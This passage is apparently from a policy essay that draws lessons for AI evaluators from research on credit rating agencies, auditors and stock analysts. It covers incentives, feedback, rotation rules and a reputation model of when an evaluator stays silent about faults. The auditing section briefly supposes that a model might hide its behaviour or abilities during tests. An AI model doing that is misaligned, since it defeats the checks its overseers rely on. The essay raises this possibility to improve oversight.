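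The better average does not help an investor who bought the tenth bank's deal. Kempf suggests barring analysts only from moving to firms they have recently rated, because a ban on all moves to banks would remove the incentive to do good work along with the incentive to do favours. Anyone who writes cooling-off terms for AI evaluators faces the same choice. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed American financial regulation after the crisis, did not ban moves. According to Kempf, it requires agencies to disclose certain transfers and review the ratings issued by analysts who leave for firms they rated.

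Kempf's results also imply that if banks hire the most accurate analysts away from Moody's, the analysts there can become less accurate as a group even while each one improves. AI developers recruit from the organisations that test them and can usually pay more. If they also choose the best evaluators, the average skill of those who remain could stay flat for years even as evaluators learn.

### Did ratings improve after 2008?

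The failure of so many highly rated mortgage securities gave agencies unusually clear feedback. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier for investors to sue agencies and for regulators to punish them. If penalties improve accuracy, ratings should have become more accurate after that.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested this on 26,625 rating announcements for American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012. They left out structured products because that market had changed too much for a fair comparison. Their raw figures look like this:

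| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | BB+ | BBB− |
| Junk ratings not followed by default within a year, as a share of all ratings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average change in bond price around a downgrade | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| Average change in share price, relative to the market, around a downgrade | −2.46% | −1.25% |

The average rating rose because companies' finances recovered after the recession. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before it. They call a junk rating a "false warning" if the bond doesn't default within a year, and the adjusted odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. Agencies had become stricter than the companies' condition seemed to justify.

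This measure sets a harsh standard for the agencies. Few junk bonds default within a year, so nearly every junk rating counts as a false warning, even though a BB+ rating does not predict default within twelve months. The result held when the researchers allowed two years, but that is still a short time. The result also depends on the adjustment, because the share of false warnings fell without it.

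The price changes are better evidence that downgrades had become less informative, because they reflect how investors interpreted the news. Prices may also have moved more during the crisis because investors were nervous, which would exaggerate the later decline. But bond investors' reactions to upgrades hardly changed, and the drop in their reactions to downgrades was concentrated in industries where Fitch's share was low and Moody's and S&P had the most future business to protect. A general return to calm would not obviously produce that pattern.

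Dimitrov and colleagues attribute the change to the penalties agencies face. An agency may be sued if it gives an investment-grade rating to a company that defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a junk rating for a company that survives. A lower rating is therefore safer for an agency that wants to look careful. Concern for reputation can bias a judgment even when no client is asking for a favour, and here it pushes ratings down, while payment by borrowers pushes them up.

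The study cannot show whether agencies also missed fewer defaults, because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating. It therefore cannot show whether the agencies' judgment had worsened or they had only moved the threshold for a warning.

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reaches a more favourable conclusion. He finds that corporate ratings did not get worse during the crisis and that most of his tests show improvement afterwards, which he attributes to public criticism and pressure from regulators. He also finds that sophisticated investors relied on ratings less. The disagreement may come partly from how each study weighs missed defaults against false warnings. It is also possible for ratings to improve and still lose influence, if investors remember the mortgage ratings more vividly than the corporate ones.

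Agencies had also tightened their standards after earlier scandals. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* finds that ratings became stricter from 2002, soon after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, and that by 2007 a company with the same finances would have been rated 1.5 notches lower. Looser ratings were associated with higher default rates, so some tightening was probably justified. This is compatible with Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings rose in industries where Fitch grew, because their comparison removed changes common to all industries. Dimitrov and colleagues cite research that found faster downgrades and more accurate ratings after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed the scandals.

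These improvements came after public failure and new law, when the agencies already had decades of practice. Some of the old bias also remained. S&P and Moody's paid to settle claims by the US government that they had inflated mortgage ratings before the crisis, but the settlements do not seem to have stopped agencies from favouring some borrowers. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) finds that agencies were less likely to downgrade a company, and slower to do it, when a downgrade would have made its loans more expensive.

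Excessive caution can also do harm. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) estimates that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar unrated companies, apparently because they feared another downgrade. An AI evaluator who could be sued for approving a dangerous model, but never for condemning a safe one, would have the same reason as the agencies to warn too often. Developers might then take each warning less seriously, as bond investors seem to have done with downgrades.

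## Company auditors under public inspection

A company pays its auditors to check whether its published accounts are free of serious error. Brundage and colleagues trace the modern profession to the 19th century, so auditors have had plenty of time to learn. But an auditor can approve false accounts without anyone finding out, whereas a rating agency's mistakes eventually show up as defaults. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore set up an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which rechecks a selection of audits every year and publishes the results.

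### Misses that nobody finds

Nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden, but suppose for illustration that one client in 100 falsifies its accounts each year. An auditor who approved all accounts without reading them would be right 99% of the time. An auditor with ten clients a year would encounter only about three frauds in a 30-year career, and would learn of a missed one only if a whistleblower, a bankruptcy or a later auditor exposed it.

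Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, listed the feedback that auditors get. It includes the results of their own tests during the audit, but these can leave a mistaken judgment uncorrected. An auditor who judges a client's controls to be sound will do fewer detailed tests, and so is less likely to find an error that would prove the judgment wrong.

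Colleagues review a company auditor's work during the audit, and other reviewers may look at it a year or two later. These reviewers mainly check whether auditors followed professional standards and documented the reasons for their decisions. Lawsuits provide feedback on outcomes, but they are rare and come more than two years after the audit.

Davis and Solomon concluded that experience is a poor guide to an auditor's expertise. Auditors regularly practice making judgments they can defend, but those judgments aren't necessarily correct. Competition may not remove weak auditors, because firms also keep and promote people who are good at attracting clients.

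### What researchers count instead

Nobody knows how many published accounts are false, so researchers can't calculate an auditor's miss rate. They use several substitutes:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements (corrections of published accounts) | Errors that the auditor let through | Leaves out errors that nobody found |
| Unusual accruals | Signs that managers flattered the profits | A real change in the business can look the same |
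| Warnings about a client's survival or financial controls | Willingness to give bad news | Some warnings may be false alarms |
| Inspection deficiencies | Audits with too little evidence behind them | The accounts may still be right |

Accruals are income and costs that a company records at a different time from the cash payment, such as a sale on credit. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales and equipment, and treat the rest as unusual. If they predict accruals of 3% of assets and the company reports 8%, its managers may have exaggerated profits, or it may have given customers longer to pay.

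Restatements are the closest thing to confirmed audit misses, but a rise in their number can mean either that audits got worse or that auditors got better at finding past errors. A new auditor who uncovers three old errors, for example, will cause three restatements.

### Long relationships with a client

An auditor who returns to the same company every year learns how it makes money and where errors tend to appear in its accounts. The auditor may also grow friendly with the managers or stop looking closely.

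Most studies suggest that the knowledge matters more. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. They found that accounts were of lower quality when the audit firm had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight, and they found no decline in quality after nine years or more.

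Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, list many similar results, including more restatements and more fraudulent accounts at companies with newer auditors. They also cite a study of internal reviews at one of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Reviewers rated first-year audits of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lower than those in the following years.

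Research on partners, the senior auditors in charge of each audit, also finds little sign of harm from long service. *Does increased Audit Partner Tenure reduce Audit Quality?* finds lower unusual accruals at small clients whose partner had served more than seven years, and no clear relationship at large clients.

These results look like learning, but companies with weak accounts may also change auditors more often. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have troubled accounts and quarrel with their auditors, so they change auditors every three years, while the other 80 change every 12. At any time, about 40 companies will have an auditor in its first three years. Half of those 40 will have troubled accounts, compared with none of the other 60. New auditors will therefore seem much worse even if all auditors are equally good.

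Singer and Zhang reduced this problem by studying how long misstatements lasted. They measured the auditor's tenure when each misstatement began, then counted the annual reports the misstatement affected. Because they measured tenure at the start, the length of the misstatement could not have affected it.

Compared with auditors of medium tenure, newer auditors had misstatements that lasted about 9% less time, and longer-serving auditors had ones that lasted about 6% longer. Within the first ten years, each extra year of tenure added about 2% to a misstatement's duration. At that rate, a misstatement that would last two years under a first-year auditor would last nearly five months longer under an auditor in its tenth year.

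The collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 2002 provided another test, because its clients had to find new auditors whether or not their accounts were sound. Misstatements at these companies ended sooner than at similar companies that kept their auditors, which is good evidence that changing auditors helps. But anyone who took over from Andersen just after the Enron scandal had unusual reason to distrust its work, so an ordinary change of auditor might help less.

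The results on tenure may be compatible. A new auditor may misjudge a client's estimates for lack of knowledge, yet be quicker to question an error that the previous auditor had accepted. Singer and Zhang's data include only misstatements that someone found, and don't identify who found them, so companies or the SEC may have found some of them rather than the auditors.

### When the law forces a change

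Since 2016 the European Union has required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow extensions. The PCAOB wanted a similar rule, but Congress blocked it in 2013. American law requires only a new audit partner after five years. The European Commission considered partner rotation insufficient because the new partner would still face pressure to keep the client.

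The best limit on an auditor's tenure is unclear. Singer and Zhang found that misstatements lasted longer as tenure grew, but only during the first ten years, so a ten-year limit would come after most of the harm. But if an auditor's first three years are weak, a five-year limit would put 60% of a company's audits in those years, compared with 30% under a ten-year limit. Few countries required rotation until recently, so most research covers companies that chose when to change auditors. Rotation also leaves the new firm dependent on the same client for its fee, as it did in Gujarat.

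### What inspection changed

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public company clients every year, and smaller ones every three years. Its inspectors look for audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. According to the PCAOB's report on KPMG (2026), the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control private unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix their faults, but it hides part of their inspection record from the public.

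Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors, even those with SEC-registered clients. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. He found no difference between the groups before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

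More warnings could mean fewer missed problems or more false alarms, as with the rating agencies after 2010. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) came closer to measuring accuracy. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors reported weak controls less and less often, while more companies with misstated accounts received clean opinions on their controls. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine audits of internal controls more closely.

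Firms responded to higher deficiency rates in their control audits by giving more adverse opinions on clients' controls. They also gave more of these opinions to clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, so they were catching problems they would previously have missed. Fees rose too, probably because the firms did more work. False alarms are harder to count, because a company can have weak controls before any error gets through.

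These gains could come from feedback or from fear of penalties. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) provides some evidence for feedback. It found that foreign auditors' work for clients not listed in the United States improved after the auditors' first PCAOB inspection, by more than the threat of inspection could explain. The PCAOB's mandate doesn't cover audits of these clients, so the auditors had probably applied what they learned from inspectors to them.

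The departure of weak auditors also contributed to better audits after Sarbanes-Oxley. DeFond and Lennox cite their own earlier finding that the law led small, low-quality audit firms to leave the market. They also cite research that found little evidence that American companies change auditors after a bad inspection report. As with Irregular, clients seem slow to punish an evaluator's errors.

### A deficiency rate that fell from 26% to 8%

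The PCAOB published its latest results for the six largest firms in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with too little evidence:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
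| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

For all the firms it inspected, including small ones, the PCAOB reported a fall from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024.

These rates depend on which audits the inspectors choose. According to Ho and Flook, the PCAOB picks most audits because it considers them risky and picks some at random. Suppose 30% of risky audits and 5% of ordinary ones are deficient. If risky audits make up 80% of the sample, the deficiency rate is 25%. If inspectors cut that share to 40%, the rate falls to 15%, even if no auditor has improved. The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own body, likewise warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that results may not be comparable between firms or years.

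The inspectors may also have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that under President Trump the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The commentary gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement in 2025.

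The commentary speculates that the board removed some findings after firms objected. Part of its evidence is that the dates of the Big Four reports span nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date the year before. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement, some of which may well be real.

The earlier rise in deficiencies is also hard to interpret. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a Big Four deficiency rate of 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. Auditors probably did not lose that much skill in two years, although staff turnover could have made audits worse.

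The PCAOB could allow a fairer comparison by publishing separate results for the audits it chose at random. But detecting a fall from 20% to 10% would take about 200 randomly chosen audits in each year, and the PCAOB inspected only 256 Big Four audits in 2025, including those not chosen at random.

Even a real fall in deficiencies would not prove that auditors had become more accurate. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. A well-documented audit can also miss a fraud. Inspectors mostly give the kind of feedback that Davis and Solomon described, so firms may mainly learn what inspectors want. Going Concern joked in *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* that the firms had worked out how to audit "to the PCAOB’s satisfaction once again".

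### What auditors learn from answers and explanations

Experiments can give auditors feedback they seldom get at work. *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge* (Bonner and Walker, 1994) tested how people learn ratio analysis, which auditors use to decide where a company's accounts might be wrong.

Suppose a company has sales of $100 million and costs of $70 million, so its profit margin is 30%. If it adds $10 million of invented sales, its margin rises to about 36%. Leaving out $6.4 million of costs instead would have almost the same effect. To tell the two errors apart, an auditor has to know what else each would change. Invented sales, for example, would usually increase the amount customers owe the company on paper.

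Bonner and Walker compared "how-to rules", a form of instruction in how to do the analysis, with "understanding rules", which cover the reasoning behind it. They combined these with practice and two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gave only the right answer, while explanatory feedback also gave the reasons:

| Instruction and practice | Did knowledge improve? |
|---|---|
| Instruction without practice | No |
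| Instruction and practice without feedback | No |
| How-to rules, practice and outcome feedback | No |
| Understanding rules, practice and outcome feedback | Yes |
| Either kind of rules, practice and explanatory feedback | Yes |

Outcome feedback therefore helped only people who already understood enough to work out why an answer was right, but Bonner and Walker found that firms and universities mostly taught how-to rules instead. Explanatory feedback did not require that understanding, but it takes up the time of senior staff, who may explain things wrongly when rushed.

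Other experiments also suggest that explanations help auditors learn. In *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing* (2001), Earley trained new auditors to judge property valuations. Explanatory feedback and asking the auditors to explain the reasoning themselves each helped, and combining them worked best. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997) found that teaching people categories of accounting error helped them learn from later experience how often each category occurred.

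These studies measured learning on narrow tasks with known answers, so they do not show that the same training would help an auditor find fraud. They suggest that an AI evaluator would learn more from an explanation of why its tests missed faults than from a list of those faults. Anthropic's re-examination of the Irregular incidents produced such an explanation, but it took weeks of work.

### Lessons for AI auditors

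Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a company's accounts, since both contain company claims that an outsider can check. The comparison is useful but optimistic about current system cards. Accounting rules define what a sales figure means, whereas AI developers, as they note, often make claims too vague to verify.

The paper also warns against auditing one's own work. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had to judge arrangements it had helped design. Apollo Research has also combined assessments with advice on developers' safety frameworks. There is no evidence that this has biased its findings, but an auditor who helped write a safety framework would find it awkward to report that it was inadequate.

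Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record at detecting deliberate fraud. They point to scandals such as Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company, but these cases don't show how often auditors miss fraud. Still, fraud is plausibly harder to find than honest error because the people committing it can falsify the records that the auditor checks. An AI auditor could face the same problem if a developer withholds evidence. It could also face it if a model hides its behaviour during tests, even when the developer cooperates honestly.

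The paper recommends that AI audits either explicitly exclude some risks of deception or invest in unusually deep access, intensive testing and strong penalties for misleading the auditor. Stating the exclusions would at least keep readers from expecting too much of the audit. Many people make this mistake with financial audits, believing they guarantee there was no fraud when auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

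Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Research on inspections suggests this could improve AI audits. But to show whether auditors had improved, the new body would have to show that its own standards had stayed the same. To check this, its inspectors could regrade a few old audits each year without knowing the original grades.

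The AI evaluation field may still be too small for deficiency rates to be useful. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, while Apollo lists 16 assessments for system cards over about two years. If inspectors examined all 16, and Apollo's true deficiency rate had fallen from 20% to 10% halfway through, they would expect to find about two deficient assessments in the first eight and one in the next eight. An inspector's detailed explanations to each evaluator would probably be more useful than its statistics.

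## Stock analysts

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and the companies report the actual figures within months. Most of the analysts in this research work for brokerage houses, which trade shares for investors. Many large brokerage houses also do investment banking, which includes underwriting (selling a company's new shares for a fee). An analyst may therefore be forecasting the earnings of their employer's client.

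Few paid evaluators have longer individual records than stock analysts. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) used I/B/E/S, a commercial database with the dated forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. An analyst followed about nine companies a year on average. Companies announce their earnings every quarter, so an analyst could compare forecasts with about 37 results a year. Analysts therefore have the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought people need to become experts.

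### Four studies of experience

*Do Security Analysts Improve Their Performance with Experience?* (Mikhail, Walther and Willis, 1997) used forecasts from 1980 to 1995 and measured experience as the number of earlier quarters in which an analyst had forecast a particular company's earnings. According to *The financial analyst forecasting literature* (Ramnath, Rock and Shane, 2008), a review of about 250 papers, the study found that analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate as they gained experience of a company, but their recommendations to buy or sell its shares did not become more profitable. Feedback may explain the difference, because an earnings forecast has a definite answer, while a share price can rise or fall for reasons the analyst could not have foreseen.

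Clement (1999) reached a similar conclusion from I/B/E/S forecasts made between 1983 and 1994. According to Ramnath and colleagues' summary, experienced analysts and those at large brokerage houses were more accurate, while those who followed many companies or industries were less accurate.

Jacob, Lys and Neale (1999), in *Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts*, cast doubt on the idea that analysts learn. In forecasts from 1981 to 1992, they found that accuracy rose with practice, but this relationship disappeared once they controlled for each analyst's aptitude for forecasting a particular company. Errors in measuring experience probably don't explain this, because the result held for a smaller group of analysts whose experience they could measure accurately.

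Clement, Koonce and Lopez (2007), in *The roles of task-specific forecasting experience and innate ability*, measured experience more narrowly, by whether analysts had forecast earnings around earlier restructurings. In a restructuring, a company might close plants or cut staff and record large one-off costs. Analysts with this experience forecast earnings more accurately around later restructurings, even after the researchers allowed for innate ability. If AI evaluators learn in the same way, how often they have tested for a particular fault would matter more than their years in the job.

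Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2003), in *The Effect of Experience on Security Analyst Underreaction*, found that analysts tend to give too little weight to a company's past earnings, and that this error shrinks as they gain experience with the company. But Pandes (2013) found that experienced analysts were more overconfident than beginners, especially about companies whose prospects were hard to judge. Analysts may learn to correct an error that shows up every quarter but not learn how much to trust their own judgment when the evidence is poor.

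### Why the answer depends on who stays

Jacob and colleagues' result could come from selection. If analysts tend to drop the companies they forecast badly, analysts who have covered a company for a long time will be more accurate than newcomers even if nobody has learned anything.

The usual remedy is to compare each analyst's forecasts with their own earlier ones for the same company. But this can hide learning, because survival depends partly on luck. Suppose all analysts are equally good, and each has an error of either 10% or 20% in any year, with equal chances. If everyone who is unlucky in the first year leaves, those who remain had an error of 10% that year and will average 15% afterwards. They will seem to have become worse, though their skill is unchanged. If learning reduced their later errors by a third, their average would stay at 10%, and they would seem not to have improved.

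The truth could therefore lie between the simple and corrected comparisons. Hong and Kubik likewise warn that studies of lasting differences between analysts may need to account for those who lose or change jobs because of their forecasts. Some analysts also leave the database to work at investment funds rather than because they failed, and they seem to forecast about as well as those who stay.

Differences in skill between analysts do last. *Do Security Analysts Exhibit Persistent Differences in Stock Picking* (Mikhail, Walther and Willis, 2004) found that analysts whose past recommendations had earned the most continued to outperform others. *How Skilled Are Security Analysts?* puts the persistence of performance at 0.27, which suggests that roughly a quarter of an analyst's lead in one period carries over to the next.

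Ramnath and colleagues also describe a 1997 study by Sinha, Brown and Das in which the best analysts stayed ahead in later periods but the worst did not stay behind. Some of the worst may have improved, or they may have been unlucky at first, or the least able may have left. Another study in the review, by Brown, found that past accuracy alone predicted future accuracy as well as a model based on experience and other characteristics. A developer or regulator choosing an AI evaluator should therefore probably give more weight to its track record, if it has one, than to its age.

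### What brokerage houses reward

Hong and Kubik tested whether accuracy also helps an analyst's career. They treated the ten brokerage houses ranked highest each year by the magazine *Institutional Investor* as the best places to work. These houses employed about 23% of analysts and could pay an analyst more than $15 million a year. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, 7.8% of those at the top houses moved to a lesser house in a typical year, and 2.7% of those at lesser houses moved up.

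Hong and Kubik scored accuracy by ranking all the analysts who followed the same company in the same year, which allows for some companies being harder to forecast than others. The best analyst received 100 and the worst 0, and each analyst's overall score was the average over three years. Hong and Kubik called a forecast optimistic if it was above the consensus, the average of the other analysts' forecasts.

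| Analyst's record over three years | Chance of moving down from a top house | Chance of moving up to one |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate 10% | 62% higher | 52% lower |
| Most accurate 10% | 32% lower, but could be chance | 41% higher |
| Most optimistic 10%, allowing for accuracy | 38% lower | 90% higher |

Brokerage houses rewarded accuracy, but they seem to have rewarded optimism more. This is probably because optimism encourages investors to buy shares, which earns the house trading commissions and helps it win underwriting business. Unusual pessimism had no clear effect on an analyst's career.

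These percentages are less precise than they look because few analysts moved up or down. At the average rate, the 1,866 observations of analysts at top houses would include only about 145 moves down. Hong and Kubik also couldn't observe why a house hired anyone. For example, a house might have hired optimistic analysts because they were better at selling their ideas.

Evidence about companies whose shares an analyst's employer had recently underwritten makes a conflict of interest more likely. On average, these clients made up about 3% of the companies an analyst followed. Among analysts who followed none of them, poor accuracy raised the chance of moving down by about six percentage points. When the clients' share was five percentage points higher, poor accuracy raised that chance by about two points less, and optimism lowered it by about three points more. Both results are significant only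 at the 10% level.

The penalty for inaccuracy also shrank during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Being among the least accurate analysts raised the chance of moving down by 8.1 percentage points before 1996, but by only about 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000. The reward for optimism seems to have grown, though that change could more easily be due to chance. This fits Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model of rating agencies, which predicts that accuracy falls when current business is most profitable.

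Fame also gave analysts some protection. Poor accuracy raised the chance of moving down by 5.2 percentage points for most analysts, but by only about 1.6 points for those whom fund managers had voted best in their industry. A famous AI evaluator might likewise keep contracts that a newcomer would lose after the same errors.

Hong and Kubik found that accuracy predicted analysts' job moves when it was measured relative to other analysts, but not when it was measured by the size of an analyst's errors alone. Employers apparently judged analysts against others doing the same task. Such comparisons are harder in AI because two outside evaluators seldom answer the same question about the same model.

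### When pleasing a company improves accuracy

An analyst can also have reasons to please the company itself. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, identified analysts who switched from an optimistic forecast to a pessimistic one before the earnings announcement. Managers presumably like this pattern because the early forecast supports the share price and the later one is easy to beat. These analysts were less likely to be fired, and their forecasts were more accurate.

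Friendly analysts were probably more accurate because they got better information. Ke and Yu studied the years before Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that restricts companies from giving selected analysts important information before the public gets it. The analysts' accuracy was therefore not a sign of independence.

Access could have the same effect in AI. A developer might give an agreeable evaluator more time and better access than a critical one, which would help the agreeable evaluator find more faults. Even if it then toned down the most embarrassing findings, its record might still look better than the critical evaluator's.

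### Young analysts and the consensus

Agreeing with other analysts is another way to protect a career. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied forecasts from 1983 to 1996 and found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

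The young analysts behaved as if they knew this. They stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised forecasts more often. Waiting lets an analyst see what others think, but makes the forecast less useful to investors.

This caution probably means investors get less information. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more accurate than forecasts that followed the crowd. Experienced analysts and those with a good record were also more likely to make bold forecasts. A beginner may still be right to stay near the consensus, because someone with weak evidence should give more weight to what others think.

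Researchers disagree about whether analysts as a whole shift their forecasts toward the consensus. Ramnath and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, which found that analysts have a strong tendency to exaggerate their differences from it. Young analysts could still be more cautious than older ones even if the average analyst exaggerates.

Boldness is not a reliable sign of skill either. Another study in the review, by Clarke and Subramanian, found that both very good and very poor forecasters tend to be bold. A poor forecaster who expects to lose the job anyway risks little by making a bold forecast.

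### How career concerns can help or harm accuracy

In economic theory, career concerns can make people either more or less accurate. In Bengt Holmström's model, neither workers nor employers know how able a worker is, and employers judge ability by results. Workers therefore work harder than they otherwise would. This incentive is strongest early in a career, because each new result matters less as the record grows.

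Career concerns of this kind improve accuracy, as they seem to have done for Moody's analysts who hoped to join a bank. *Analyst ability and research effort* (2023) reports that less experienced stock analysts, who have no long record, supply more types of forecast than experienced ones, which fits the theory.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed how the same ambition can make people hide what they know. In their model, able managers usually agree because they tend to see the same truth, while less able managers see unrelated noise. Someone who disagrees with a colleague therefore looks less able, and a shared mistake damages a manager's reputation less than a mistake made alone.

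Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) found that an expert working alone who wants to seem well informed may also move a report towards what observers already expect, even if the observers will later learn the truth. Observers who understand this will discount the report, so some of the expert's information never reaches them.

### An example of alarm and silence

A simplified AI evaluation shows how this can happen. An evaluator examines a model and gets a signal, which is private evidence that the model is faulty or sound. Half the evaluators are skilled and get the right signal 90% of the time. The other half get it 60% of the time. Evaluators don't know which kind they are and care only about being thought skilled. Observers assume that every evaluator reports honestly.

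Suppose 30% of models have a fault and nobody ever learns which ones. A skilled evaluator gets an alarm signal for 34% of models (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), and an unskilled one for 46% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4). Most models are sound, and unskilled evaluators get more alarm signals because they misread more of these sound models. After an alarm, observers therefore estimate a 42.5% chance that the evaluator is skilled (0.34 ÷ (0.34 + 0.46)). After silence, they estimate a 55% chance (0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 0.54)).

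An evaluator who receives an alarm signal therefore does better by staying silent, even though the model has a 56% chance of being faulty.

Now suppose observers always learn the truth. They rate an evaluator's chance of being skilled at 60% after a correct report and 20% after a wrong one. An evaluator whose alarm signal has a 56.25% chance of being right can expect a rating of 0.5625 × 60% + 0.4375 × 20%, or 42.5%, from reporting it. Silence is correct only if the signal is wrong, so it gives an expected rating of 37.5%, and the evaluator now does better by reporting honestly.

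But feedback is not enough if faults are rare. If only 5% of models have one, an alarm signal is right about 14% of the time, so silence is the safer choice:

| Share of models with a fault | Do observers learn the truth? | Expected belief in skill after an alarm | Expected belief in skill after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 42.5% | 55% |
| 30% | Yes | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| 5% | No | 25.5% | 59.3% |
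| 5% | Yes | 25.5% | 54.5% |

With these levels of skill and full feedback, evaluators benefit from raising an alarm only if more than 25% of models have a fault. If 5% did, ambitious evaluators would never raise an alarm. They would be right about 95% of models but would report none of the faults, including the three-quarters that their signals detected.

### Which assumptions matter

The example assumes that observers learn about missed faults as reliably as about false alarms. But a developer is more likely to investigate an alarm than to recheck a clean report. If 30% of models have a fault and the developer checks every alarm but no clean reports, silence again brings 55%, compared with 42.5% for an alarm. For honesty to be the better choice, the developer would have to recheck about 71% of clean reports, chosen at random. The back-checks in Gujarat covered only 20% of readings, but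 the researchers also tied auditors' pay to the results.

It also matters that evaluators don't know how skilled they are. If they did know, 30% of models had a fault and observers learned the truth, skilled evaluators would report alarms because their alarms would be right 79% of the time, while unskilled evaluators would stay silent because theirs would be right only 39% of the time. This pattern resembles Clement and Tse's finding that analysts with better records are bolder. But if only 5% of models had a fault, even a skilled evaluator's alarms would be right only about 32% of the time, so skilled evaluators would still do better to stay silent.

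Observers might also realise that evaluators have a reason to stay silent. If observers expect silence from everyone, a silent evaluator's reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than the 42.5% or less that would follow an alarm if observers took it at face value. Evaluators would lose this reason to stay silent only if observers came to see a rare alarm as a sign of unusual skill.

When faults are rare, much of the difficulty comes from requiring a yes-or-no report. An evaluator who thinks a fault is 14% likely has useful information that a yes-or-no answer would either overstate or hide. If the client asked for a probability and paid according to the Brier score, the evaluator would expect to earn the most by answering 14%.

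Real evaluators also care about more than their reputation for skill. Hong and Kubik suggest that conscience may keep some analysts from accepting managers' optimistic estimates. It could also lead an AI evaluator to give an unpopular warning.

Another remedy is to give evaluators a bonus for each real fault they find. Suppose each percentage point in observers' belief that an evaluator is skilled is worth $1,000 in future work. If 5% of models have a fault and observers learn which ones do, reporting an alarm lowers the expected value of the evaluator's reputation by about $29,000 compared with staying silent. Only about 14% of alarms prove right, so the bonus would have to exceed about $213,000 per confirmed fault to make reporting worthwhile.

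Too large a bonus encourages false alarms. When 5% of models have a fault, an evaluator whose signal indicates that the model is sound would raise an alarm only if the bonus exceeded $2.24 million. When 30% have one, the threshold is $240,000. A $300,000 bonus would therefore keep reports honest in the first case but cause false alarms in the second. The client could prevent this by charging a penalty for each false alarm, but the penalty would have to be low enough that evaluators still reported real suspicions.

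A red-teamer with a working jailbreak doesn't face this choice, because the developer can verify the attack by running it. The incentive to stay silent is strongest for an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities but cannot prove it.

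## Forecasting tournaments

Stock analysts often forecast the earnings of companies that their employers want as clients, but forecasters in a tournament have no such client. The organisers write the questions, collect everyone's probabilities and score them after the deadline. If evaluators elsewhere fail to improve mainly because they need to please someone, people in these tournaments should get better with practice.

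### The Good Judgment Project

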